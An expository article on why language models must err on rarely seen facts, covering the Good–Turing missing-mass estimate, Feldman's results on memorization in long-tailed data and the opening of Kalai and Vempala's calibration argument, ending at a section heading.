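# Lower bounds on a model's errors about facts seen rarely in training

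## How can facts seen once tell us about facts never seen?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, which lets it both predict and write text. These models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, usually called hallucinations. Some hallucinations have mundane causes, such as mistakes in the training text. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from examples, has identified another cause that would remain even if the training text had no mistakes, however large the model. Some facts can't be inferred from any pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them.

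Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts of the same kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. A corpus, the body of text from which a model learns, will give Einstein's birthday many times, some people's exactly once, perhaps in an obituary, and many people's never. Systematic facts, on the other hand, follow from a rule. A learner that has worked out the rule for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair.

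In a long-tailed distribution, where rare items together hold a large share of the probability, a learner must memorize examples it has seen only once to come close to the best possible accuracy. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model (one whose probabilities agree with how often things occur) must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts roughly as often as its training data contains facts seen once.

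Both claims are lower bounds. A lower bound on error is an error rate that no learner can beat. For example, nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin and be wrong less than half the time in the long run, and one can prove this without examining any particular prediction method. Theorists usually prove such bounds under ideal conditions for the learner, so that the errors can't be blamed on poor conditions. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors and that the world never changes. Messier text should, if anything, lead to more errors, though they concede that some features of real text might help.

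Developers build a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it gives high probability to a very large corpus, commonly by having it predict each word from the words before it. This produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, often with the further aim of reducing hallucinations. The second claim, about falsehoods, applies to base models because pretraining rewards good prediction, which brings calibration with it, whereas post-training can undo that calibration.

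A model can get the facts seen once that both claims mention right, because a good learner stores a fact that occurs even once in the corpus. The unavoidable errors concern facts that the corpus never contained. The second claim uses the number of facts seen once to measure how much is missing, a method that dates from the 1940s.

### The missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a learner has received *n* statements of people's birthdays, each drawn independently from some source. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement gives a birthday that none of the first *n* gave, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the facts the learner has not seen. We can only estimate it, because it depends on which statements the learner happened to receive and on the unknown probabilities of the facts.

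Alan Turing faced this problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount the story as Turing's colleague I. J. Good told it. Part of the key to a message was a sequence of three letters, which the operator chose from a book listing all such sequences in random order. Because people do not open books at random, an operator was likely to land on an entry that someone had already used, such as one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing had a list of the entries used so far and wanted to know the chance that the current one was on it.

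Good published the solution after the war, with Turing's permission, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), using animals instead of codebooks as the example. A naturalist catches *N* animals, finds that *n*₁ species turned up exactly once, and asks how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The answer is approximately *n*₁/*N*. Good credited Turing with the formula behind it and said the same theory would apply to literary vocabulary, accident proneness and chess openings. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes its use in biology, where the missing mass is the chance of meeting a genetic variant that no earlier genome contained. An estimate of this chance helps researchers decide how many more genomes to sequence.

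A singleton is a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training samples. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the singleton rate.

Suppose we have seen ten statements of birthdays. Four give person A's birthday, two give B's, and C, D, E and F have one statement each. Four of the ten samples are singletons, so the estimate is 4/10, meaning that about four in ten future statements should be about someone new.

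The learner needs to set aside some probability for people it has never heard of, even if this amount looks like a lot. The most obvious alternative is to use the observed frequencies as the probabilities, which sets aside nothing. A gets 40 percent, B gets 20, and the other four get 10 each, for a total of 100. The usual objective of pretraining corresponds to measuring error by relative entropy. Mourtada (2025) points out in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* that under this measure, a predictor that gives zero probability to something possible incurs an infinite penalty. A language model therefore has to give some probability to sequences of words that its corpus does not contain.

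Laplace's remedy was to add one to every count, including the zeros. This gives unseen possibilities some probability, but the amount depends on how many possibilities one lists. If the ten statements came from a population of ten people, Laplace's rule would give the four unseen people a total of 20 percent of the probability. With a population of 1,000, the unseen share would rise to 98 percent on the same evidence. The Good–Turing estimate is 40 percent in both cases, and using it doesn't require knowing the population size.

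Much of the probability assigned to unseen facts is taken from the singletons. Good's general formula replaces a count of *r* by (*r* + 1) times the number of facts seen *r* + 1 times, divided by the number seen *r* times. In the example, one fact occurs twice and four occur once, so each singleton's count falls from 1 to 2 × 1/4, or one half, and its probability from 10 percent to 5. This corrects for selection, because many rare facts could have turned up, and the frequencies of the few that did overstate their probabilities. For A, which occurs four times, the same formula gives zero because no fact occurs five times. That result is absurd, which is why Good spent pages on smoothing the counts before using them. The estimate of the missing mass needs only the number of singletons and is usually much more reliable.

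### Two fractions that look alike

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the number of samples. In the example, 4 of the 10 samples are singletons, so the estimate is 40 percent. Singletons also make up 4 of the 6 distinct facts, or 67 percent, but that fraction does not estimate the missing mass.

Kalai and colleagues correctly define the singleton rate with the number of training samples in the denominator. However, their introduction gives an example in which 20 percent of "birthday facts" appear exactly once in the data, which a reader could easily take to mean 20 percent of the distinct birthday facts. The rate calculated that way is never smaller than the true rate, because a sample cannot contain more distinct facts than it has members. The two are equal only if no fact repeats.

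In real text, words that occur once can make up a much larger share of the vocabulary than of the text. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 distinct words in Shakespeare, of which 14,376, or 46 percent, occur once. The share of words in a newly found play that would be new is better estimated by the singleton rate, which is the share of the text that these 14,376 words fill. Their table gives an upper bound on this rate. Words that occur ten times or fewer fill 62,155 places in the text, and each of the remaining 5,229 words fills at least eleven, so the text has at least 119,674 words. The singleton rate is therefore at most about 12 percent. It must be far lower, because this bound counts words like "the" and "and" only eleven times each, when they occur thousands of times.

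### Why the estimate works

We can use the facts we have seen to measure those we have not by treating part of the sample as if it had not arrived yet. We set aside one of the ten statements and check whether the other nine contain the same fact. If they do not, the statement would have been new to someone who had read only those nine. When we do this for each statement in turn, only the statements of C, D, E and F are new relative to the rest, which is four in ten. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) builds the estimate in this way, as an average of crude tests that each leave one sample out.

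The proof takes a few lines. Let a fact have probability *p* of appearing in any one sample. All *n* samples miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and when they do, it adds *p* to the missing mass. Summing over all facts gives

expected missing mass = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For the fact to be a singleton, one sample must hit it and the other *n* − 1 must miss. There are *n* choices for the sample that hits, so the probability is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Summing over facts gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by *n* gives

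expected singleton rate = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

The two expressions differ only in the exponent. The second is exactly the expected missing mass of a sample with one member fewer, which is what leaving one out would lead one to expect. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

Σ *p*²(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

No term in this sum is negative, so the singleton rate overestimates the missing mass on average. The sum equals 1/*n* times Σ *p* · *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), where *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) is the probability that the fact is a singleton. The part after 1/*n* is therefore the expected total probability of the singletons, which cannot exceed 1. Hence the expected singleton rate exceeds the expected missing mass by at most 1/*n*.

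The argument doesn't use the number of facts or the shape of the distribution. For example, with 1,000 equally likely facts and 1,000 samples, the expected missing mass is 0.999^1000, or about 0.3677, and the expected singleton rate is 0.999^999, or about 0.3681. They differ by less than 0.0004, which is within the proof's bound of 0.001.

McAllester and Schapire prove a more general version, for the total probability of the facts that occur *k* times, and show how to reduce the remaining bias further. They also explain that this reduction is unnecessary because the random variation from one sample to another is much larger than 1/*n*.

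### How far one sample can stray

This scatter matters because a developer trains a model on a single corpus. Even if the singleton rate and the missing mass agree on average across possible corpora, they might be far apart in that one. We therefore want a guarantee that they are close for nearly every sample.

This is easy to show for the singleton rate alone. Replacing one sample with another changes the number of singletons by at most two, and so changes the rate by at most 2/*n*. McDiarmid's inequality shows that a quantity this insensitive to each of its inputs is rarely far from its average. The missing mass is harder to handle, because a single replacement could remove the only occurrence of a very probable fact and so add a large amount to the missing mass. The argument still works because very probable facts hardly ever occur only once.

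In 2000, McAllester and Schapire used this observation to prove the first rate of convergence. They chose a threshold such that, with high probability, every fact more probable than the threshold appears in the sample, and applied McDiarmid's inequality to the rest. They showed that the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass shrinks at least as fast as (ln *n*)/√*n*, whatever the distribution. They could remove the logarithm from the upper bound on the missing mass, showing that it seldom exceeds the singleton rate by more than a multiple of 1/√*n*. They left open whether the logarithm could also be removed from the lower bound on the missing mass. A lower bound on hallucination needs that second bound, because it must rule out a missing mass much smaller than the singleton rate.

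*Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* (McAllester and Ortiz, 2003) showed that the missing mass is unlikely to be far from its expected value. The missing mass is a sum with one term for each fact, equal to the fact's probability *p* if the fact is absent from the sample and zero otherwise. The terms are not independent. If the samples missed one fact, they must have landed on others, so the absence of one fact makes the absence of another less likely. Because of this, the bounds used here for sums of independent terms also hold for the missing mass. But the terms have very different sizes, and McAllester and Ortiz showed that the textbook inequalities are too crude for such a sum. *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) later gave a simpler proof with a sharper constant. The probability that the missing mass exceeds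 its expected value by more than ε is at most e^(−*n*ε²), and the probability that it falls short by more than ε is at most about e^(−1.92*n*ε²).

Kalai and Vempala put the pieces together: the bias of 1/*n*, the scatter of the singleton rate and the scatter of the missing mass. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 3√(ln(4/δ)/*n*).

No factor of ln *n* remains. With 99 percent confidence, the two differ by at most 0.73 percentage points for a million samples and 7.3 points for 10,000. For ten samples, the formula allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, so the example of A to F illustrates the calculation but is not a reliable guide to the next ten birthdays.

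*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that no estimate can do much better than Good–Turing in the worst case. The worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/*n* and 0.617/*n*, and that of every other estimate is at least 0.25/*n*. Another estimate may improve the constant, but none can guarantee an error of smaller order than 1/√*n* for all distributions.

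### Where the estimate stops

These guarantees bound the difference between the estimate and the true missing mass, not their ratio. With a million samples and a singleton rate of 20 percent, a margin of 0.73 points hardly matters. With a singleton rate of 0.1 percent, the same margin allows a missing mass anywhere from zero to eight times the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can get the ratio right in the limit for every distribution, so some assumption about the source is needed. It is enough to assume a sufficiently regular long tail, which is useful for language, where rare words and rare facts are common.

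Independence is a stronger assumption, and web text violates it because people copy. Suppose somebody duplicates each of the ten statements about A to F. Every count doubles, no singletons remain, and the estimate drops from 40 percent to zero, although the learner has learned no new birthdays. Builders of training corpora try to remove duplicates, as Kalai and Vempala observe, but a fact that one page has paraphrased from another is harder to catch. The singleton rate of a real corpus therefore depends on how carefully someone has cleaned the text and on what they counted as the same fact.

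Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not determine the number of unseen facts. A missing mass of 40 percent could consist of forty people with a probability of 1 percent each, or of four million with a probability of one ten-millionth each, and ten samples would not distinguish the two. Good mostly declined to estimate the number of unseen species. Efron and Thisted estimated that Shakespeare knew at least about 35,000 words he never used, and stated that no upper bound is possible.

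The estimate gives only the size of the unseen share. It doesn't identify the new people or their birthdays, so the missing mass is not by itself an error rate. If the ten statements had been sums with the same pattern of repeats, the estimate would still be 40 percent, but a learner that had worked out how to add could get every unseen sum right.

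## Why must an accurate learner memorize examples it has seen only once?

A learner that has found a rule, such as how to add, can answer cases it has never seen. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) studied problems where the answer to one case may reveal nothing about the next. The work started from a puzzle about neural networks, the layered programs used in modern image recognition and language models. Image classifiers commonly match the labels of 95 to 100 percent of their training pictures but only 50 to 80 percent of new ones. To match that many training labels, they must reproduce even wrong labels and the labels of bizarre pictures, which no pattern in the data supports. When researchers replaced every label in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a random one, standard training methods still fitted more than 90 percent of the random labels.

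Feldman proved that when the data have a long tail, a learner loses accuracy on new cases if it doesn't memorize examples that fit no pattern. Textbooks treat this memorization as a fault. The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes a model for complexity so that it doesn't memorize such examples.

### The setting

There are *N* points, each with one label, and no point resembles any other. In the case that matters most, the labels are arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. The learner receives *n* samples, each a point with its correct label. It must then label a new point from the same source.

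Some points come up more often than others. The learner may know the list of possible frequencies, but not which point has which. For instance, it might know that a few people appear in print constantly and most hardly ever, without knowing who the few are. For each point, we pick a frequency at random from the list, then rescale the frequencies so that they add up to one.

Feldman compares each learner's error rate with the lowest rate any learner could achieve from the same samples. The difference is the learner's excess error.

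### What a single sighting reveals

Suppose a learner sees 1,000 samples and there are two equally likely labels. Half of the total probability is spread evenly over 500 common points (1/1,000 each), and the other half over 500,000 rare points (1/1,000,000 each). About 184 of the common points will appear exactly once in the sample, as will about 500 of the rare ones. This gives the learner about 684 singletons, and nothing distinguishes the common ones from the rare ones.

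The label of a common point is worth storing because that point will make up one in every 1,000 future cases, while the label of a rare point is almost worthless. Discarding only the 500 rare labels would lower accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, but the learner can't tell which labels are rare, so it has to treat all 684 alike. If it discards them all, it must guess the labels of 184 common points, which make up 18.4 percent of future cases. It gets half of those wrong, so its error rate rises by about 9 percentage points. It does better to store all 684 labels, including the 500 it will almost certainly never use.

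This is the central argument of Feldman's paper, which uses a mixture of the same shape. Feldman calls points with frequencies near 1/*n* atypical and much rarer ones outliers. A learner that has seen a point only once can't tell which kind it is, so to benefit from the atypical points it has to memorize the outliers too.

Even though the learner stores everything, its error rate is about 34 percent, and no other learner can do better. About 68 percent of future cases involve points that the sample did not contain, and the learner guesses half of these wrong.

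### The theorem

Feldman's main theorem covers any list of frequencies and any number of labels. For every learner and every set of *n* samples,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + Σ *τ*_ℓ × (number of points seen ℓ times that the learner mislabels).

The sum runs over ℓ = 1, 2, …, *n*, and *τ*_ℓ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared exactly ℓ times. For singletons it is

*τ*₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)],

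where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen point and E denotes the average over its possible values. As in the proof of the Good–Turing estimate, a point with frequency α is a singleton with probability *n*α(1 − α)^(*n*−1), so the formula is an average of the possible frequencies in which each one counts in proportion to that probability. In the example above, 184 of the 684 singletons are common points, so *τ*₁ is about 0.27 × 1/1,000.

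The proof works because we assigned frequencies independently of labels. How often each point appears in the sample therefore gives no information about the labels, and the labels give none about the frequencies. As a result, the expected error on any point is its expected frequency multiplied by the probability that the learner labels it wrongly.

The learner's error is the sum of these products over all the points. A point that appeared ℓ times has an expected frequency of *τ*_ℓ, so it contributes *τ*_ℓ if the learner mislabels it and nothing otherwise. The sample contains the correct label for every point that appeared. For a point that never appeared, the learner can do no better than choose the most probable label given the sample. Because it can choose each point's label separately, the best learner gets every seen point right and makes this best guess on every unseen one. Any seen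 point that another learner mislabels then adds *τ*_ℓ to that learner's error, which gives the theorem.

The best learner stores every label it sees and makes its best guess about the others, without using the list of frequencies. The list determines only how many more errors other learners make.

This also explains why the usual theory leads to a different conclusion. Standard results bound the gap between a model's errors in training and its errors on new cases, without assuming which frequencies are likely. Such a bound must hold even when every singleton is an outlier, in which case storing singletons achieves nothing. If a developer used one of these bounds to decide how much a model should memorize, the model would store no singletons. Feldman gets a different answer by assuming frequencies under which some singletons are probably worth storing.

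### A long tail in numbers

The standard example of a long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the *i*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*i*. Feldman considers *n* = 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 points with these frequencies. About 17 percent of the samples, or some 8,500, are singletons, meaning points that appear only once. The expected frequency of a singleton is 0.47/*n*, a little under half its observed frequency of 1/*n*. Good's formula for discounting counts gives the same figure, since about 2,000 points appear twice and 2 × 2,000/8,500 is about 0.47.

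With ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong. Its excess error is 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error rate is about 15 percent, so this learner's error rate is about 22 percent.

The 15 percent error comes from the points that the sample missed. By the Good–Turing estimate, their total probability is about the same as the singleton rate, 17 percent. The best learner guesses nine in ten of these labels wrong, so even perfect memorization leaves an error of 0.17 × 0.9, or about 15 percent. The singleton rate also determines how much a learner loses by failing to memorize the singletons, which is 7 points. With two labels instead of ten, guessing is easier, so this loss falls to 4 points and the error that remains after perfect memorization falls to 8.5 percent.

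### When a learner can skip the singletons

Memorizing singletons is worthwhile only if some points have frequencies near 1/*n*. Feldman shows that *τ*₁ is at least 1/(5*n*) times the share of probability held by points with frequencies between 1/(3*n*) and 2/*n*. If the frequencies have a wide enough gap around 1/*n*, *τ*₁ is tiny.

Suppose ten points with a probability of 5 percent each replace the 500 common points in the earlier example. Each of the ten will appear about 50 times in 1,000 samples, so a singleton is almost certainly one of the rare points. About half of the sample, or 500 points, are still singletons. Ignoring them all raises a learner's error rate by only about 0.025 percentage points. Yet the lowest possible error rate is still about 25 percent, because half of future cases involve rare points that the sample missed.

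A high singleton rate is therefore a sign of large unavoidable errors, whether or not the singletons themselves are worth storing. Whether they are worth storing depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. A Zipf distribution has no gap in its frequencies. The points with frequencies between any given value and twice that value together hold roughly the same share of the probability, about 6 percent when there are 50,000 points. A larger sample moves the critical frequency 1/*n* further down the tail, so more points become worth storing, until there are no rarer points left.

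### Fitting, memorizing and wrong labels

A model can label a training example correctly without having memorized it, if it could have worked out the label from the other examples. Feldman therefore defines an example's label memorization score as the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on all the data, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. If there are ten equally likely labels and no other clue, a learner that fits a singleton has a score of 0.9 on it, because it would have guessed the label correctly one time in ten without training on it.

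The score's average over the training examples almost exactly equals the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. A classifier that labels nearly all its training pictures correctly but only 70 percent of new ones must therefore have memorized many labels.

The theorem alone implies that a good learner must fit its singletons. It must memorize them only when it can't predict their labels from the rest of the data. The labels may be arbitrary, or the rule behind them may be too hard to find. Feldman points out that cryptographers can construct labels that follow a short rule but look random to any learner with a realistic amount of computing time. Such a learner has to memorize these labels just as it would arbitrary ones.

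The argument so far assumes that every label is correct. When some are wrong, not fitting a singleton still adds error, but less of it. The increase is now *τ*₁ multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Suppose an annotator replaces one label in five with a random choice from all ten possible labels. A label seen once is then correct with a probability of 82 percent, and every other label has a probability of 2 percent. The margin is 80 percentage points, so the learner should still predict the label it saw, even though 18 percent of the labels it stores this way are false.

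The advice changes when a mislabelled example belongs to a large group of similar ones. The learner can then detect the mistake from the group's other labels, and fitting the wrong label can do harm. Feldman suggests that developers have in effect tuned their methods to memorize aggressively because the common benchmarks contain few wrong labels, and those are mostly on unusual examples.

### From single points to groups

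Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a stored label for one picture would be useless if it applied only to that picture. Feldman extends the theorem by replacing points with subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples that share a label, such as photographs of one bird species against the sky. The long tail is now in the frequencies of the subpopulations, and a singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation.

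The extension also assumes that the model's answer on a training example carries over to the rest of its group. Without this assumption, the theorem would fail, because one could alter a model to give wrong answers on exactly its training pictures while hardly changing its accuracy on new ones. Feldman measures the strength of this link with a number λ between 0 and 1, and the error added by misfitting a singleton becomes λ*τ*₁. A method that copies the label of the most similar training example has a λ of 1 if every group is compact and far from the others. For certain linear classifiers, λ is close to 1 when the data have many dimensions and the groups are nearly unrelated. For deep networks, Feldman argues only that a strong link is likely, since they behave in some ways like both of these methods.

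### Evidence from image classifiers

An earlier experiment seemed to contradict the theory. Arpit and colleagues used regularization to make networks worse at fitting random labels, often with little effect on their accuracy with true labels, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman replies that the regularized networks were still memorizing many true labels, because nearly all the networks fitted their true training labels almost perfectly but got at most 78 percent of new cases right.

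Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this more directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Measuring memorization by the definition would mean retraining a network many times without each example, because training is partly random. For 50,000 examples, this would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the data, so any given example was in the training data of about 70 percent of the networks and absent from the rest. Comparing these two groups let them estimate the memorization scores of all the examples from the same set of networks. The comparison also shows how much each training example helps with each test example, which they call the training example's influence.

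Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet. About 32 percent of the ImageNet training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized examples were therefore more useful than average, even though they included mislabelled pictures and pictures with no recognizable subject.

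The theory also predicts that some training examples strongly affect accuracy on a few similar test examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test example by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples. The ImageNet pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9 percent of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image. The CIFAR-100 pairs included 8.9 percent of the test set.

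They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent on the whole test set and from 72.1 to 45.4 percent on the test pictures in the pairs, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Some drop was expected because they had selected the training pictures for their influence on this test set. The small effect on the other test pictures is more informative. It shows that these memorized examples helped almost exclusively with test pictures that closely resemble them, as the theory predicts for representatives of small groups.

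Some of the effect comes from flaws in the datasets. Image pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

The 1,015 pairs are far fewer than the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training examples with memorization scores above 0.25, but a test set of 10,000 pictures is too small to reveal most of the useful ones. A group that makes up 1/50,000 of the data will be missing from such a test set about four times in five. The experiments therefore show that many memorized labels are useful, but not how many are useless. They also don't test whether a better method could have told the two kinds apart, so that part of the argument still depends on the theorem.

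### Storing the whole example

Label memorization concerns only the answer attached to an example. Language models have also reproduced long passages of their training text word for word, including phone numbers and addresses that seem irrelevant to predicting other text. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) showed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks every near-optimal learner must store this kind of detail.

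One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. Each of many sources has its own random string of *d* bits. A training example contains the source's identity, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Noise may have flipped some of the bits. The learner must later predict the next bit of another fragment from one of the sources.

Brown and colleagues prove that the learner must store its singletons almost whole by turning the task into a game between two players. Alice sees the training example and sends Bob a message, which stands for the trained model. Bob sees the new fragment and must name the next bit. Alice doesn't know where Bob's fragment will end, so any bit of her example could be the one he needs. If Bob can name the right bit at nearly every position her example covers, her message must determine nearly all of the example.

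For a single source without noise, they show that a learner with an excess error of ε must retain at least

((*d* + 1)/2) × (1 − *h*(2ε)) bits.

Here (*d* + 1)/2 is the average length of an example, and *h* is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. A learner with an excess error of one percentage point must retain at least 86 percent of the average length, and a learner with no excess error must retain all of it.

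Noise makes some of this information irrelevant. A flipped bit is useless to anyone who knows the source's true string, but a learner with one example can't tell which bits were flipped, so it has to store them with the rest. Brown and colleagues measure this irrelevant information by how much an observer who already knew the true distribution could learn about the training data from the trained model. In their main case, there are as many samples as sources and all sources are equally likely, so about 37 percent of the samples are singletons. As a learner's error approaches the lowest possible, it must retain nearly everything about those singletons that the observer wouldn't already know. The amount of information it must retain is proportional to *nd*, the size of the whole training set.

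In Brown and colleagues' second task, which resembles labelling images, the learner must recognize members of a cluster. Each cluster fixes a small random subset of the *d* yes-or-no features, and the rest are random. One example doesn't reveal which features are fixed, so a near-optimal learner must again store an amount of irrelevant information proportional to *nd*. Brown and colleagues conjecture that it must also store its singletons almost whole, as in the first task. A learner that knew the true clusters could use a far smaller model, whose size grows with the logarithm of *d*.

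Their proofs concern how much information a model contains, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it. But for the cluster task, they trained simple classifiers on artificial data and attacked each one by searching for inputs it assigned to a given class with high confidence. The attack recovered, on average, more than 97 percent of the singletons' bits.

These results apply to real text only with two limitations. The proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this considerably simplifies language. They expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful and useless details and the learner can't tell which is which. The results also depend on singletons. If the number of samples grows somewhat faster than the number of sources, the singletons disappear and the bound becomes trivial.

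Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) removed this second limit in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. They consider a learner that receives *m* examples from a cluster in *d* dimensions and must distinguish new members from background points. In any one dimension, two members of the cluster are only slightly more alike than two unrelated points. The learner succeeds by adding up these slight resemblances over many dimensions, so it needs a lot of information about its examples to have even a little about a new member. A strong data processing inequality, a tool from information theory, gives a lower bound on how much it needs. For bell-shaped clusters, this bound implies that an accurate learner must store an amount of irrelevant information at least proportional to *d*/*m*.

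With a single example, the minimum is a fixed fraction of all the information in it. With ten examples, the minimum is a tenth as large, because averaging them cancels some of their accidental features. Feldman and colleagues found simple methods that come close to this minimum when *m* is below roughly the square root of *d*. How fast the minimum falls depends on the task. In the cluster task of Brown and colleagues, each additional example divides it by four.

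This slow decline means that singletons are only the extreme case. Suppose there are *k* equally common clusters. With about *k* samples, many clusters have one example each, and the older argument applies. With *k* log *k* samples, almost no cluster has just one, but each still has only about log *k*. Feldman and colleagues show that an accurate learner must still store an amount of irrelevant information proportional to the size of the training set, up to logarithmic factors.

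They connect this to language models, which sort contexts by the word likely to come next and internally represent similar contexts close together. If those contexts form a long tail of clusters, the model must solve many small problems of the kind they analysed. This is a reason to expect similar behaviour, although their theorems do not apply directly to any trained language model.

### The cost of privacy and compression

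Some developers limit memorization by training with differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one training example will hardly alter the probability of anything the trained model does, so outsiders can learn little about that example. Smaller values of a parameter ε make the guarantee stronger. Feldman shows that a private learner's chance of labelling a singleton correctly is at most about e^ε times the chance of guessing the label without having seen it. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1, the limit is about 27 percent, whereas a learner without the guarantee could store the label.

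Feldman cites results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. Better methods may narrow such gaps, but no method can close them completely when the data have a long tail. Brown and colleagues add that in their tasks, an accurate learner must store the peculiar details of unique examples, which are the details most likely to be sensitive.

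Model compression, which shrinks a model to save memory or computing time, has a similar cost because a smaller model can hold less information. The cost of either technique depends on how many examples a group has and how varied it is. Feldman calculates it for a learner whose memorization scores cannot exceed 0.5, with ten labels and Zipf frequencies:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from limited memorization |
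|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a developer trains one model on the first two populations together, with 50,000 examples from one and 10,000 from the other. The same limit on memorization applies to both, but the smaller population loses more than twice as much accuracy, and its error rate was already higher. The group in the third row has as many examples as the first but is more varied, and it also loses about twice as much accuracy as the first.

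Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed this pattern in models trained with differential privacy, and Hooker and colleagues observed it in compressed models. According to Feldman, error increased most on atypical examples in both studies. A developer could compensate by relaxing the limit for the groups that lose the most accuracy. With differential privacy, however, this gives the people in those groups less protection.

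*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues for distinguishing between rare classes, unusual but valid members of a class, and noise. The survey criticizes existing work for treating the last two alike. Methods that keep a model from memorizing noise then also discard the valid cases on which fairness to small groups depends. The survey suggests tests that might separate the two, such as whether several independently trained models agree about an example.

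Such tests are compatible with Feldman's theorem because they use hints about how common a point is, which the theorem's setting excludes. A photograph with no recognizable subject gives such a hint, so a learner could reasonably ignore the photograph. It is harder to see what the hint would be for an arbitrary fact, because a correct birthday and a misprinted one look equally plausible to a learner that has seen only one of them.

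## Why must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

Feldman's learner can't avoid errors because it has to label whichever point comes next, including points it has never seen. A language model that writes freely isn't assigned a subject, so it could avoid falsehoods by only repeating statements from an error-free corpus. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model can't do this, because calibration requires it to give unseen statements roughly the same total probability as the source of the corpus does. If nothing in the corpus separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, nearly all of the unseen statements that the model writes will be false.

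### The setting

Kalai and Vempala start with a large but finite set of plausible statements about arbitrary matters, such as birthdays. Each statement is either true or false. A source produces documents that each contain at most one of these statements, and never a false one. The learner receives *n* independently drawn documents.

The source gives every true statement some probability and every false statement none. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that "true" therefore means only that the source could produce the statement. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as false.

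The theorem treats a model only as a probability distribution over statements. Sentences that express the same fact in different words count as one statement, and the model writes without a prompt. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's internal design or on whether it writes one word at a time. Some researchers have blamed word-by-word writing for hallucinations because a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that a series of next-word probabilities can express any distribution over whole documents. Writing word by word might cause errors in a model with limited computing power, but it doesn't make them statistically necessary.

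Kalai and Vempala also draw the source at random from a collection of possible sources, and they show the learner only the documents. They do this because, if the source were fixed, a program with all of that source's facts built in would never make a mistake, whatever corpus it received. When the source is random, many different sources could have produced the same corpus, and the documents don't determine which one did. The theorem then holds for nearly every draw of source and corpus.

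### Calibration for a model that writes

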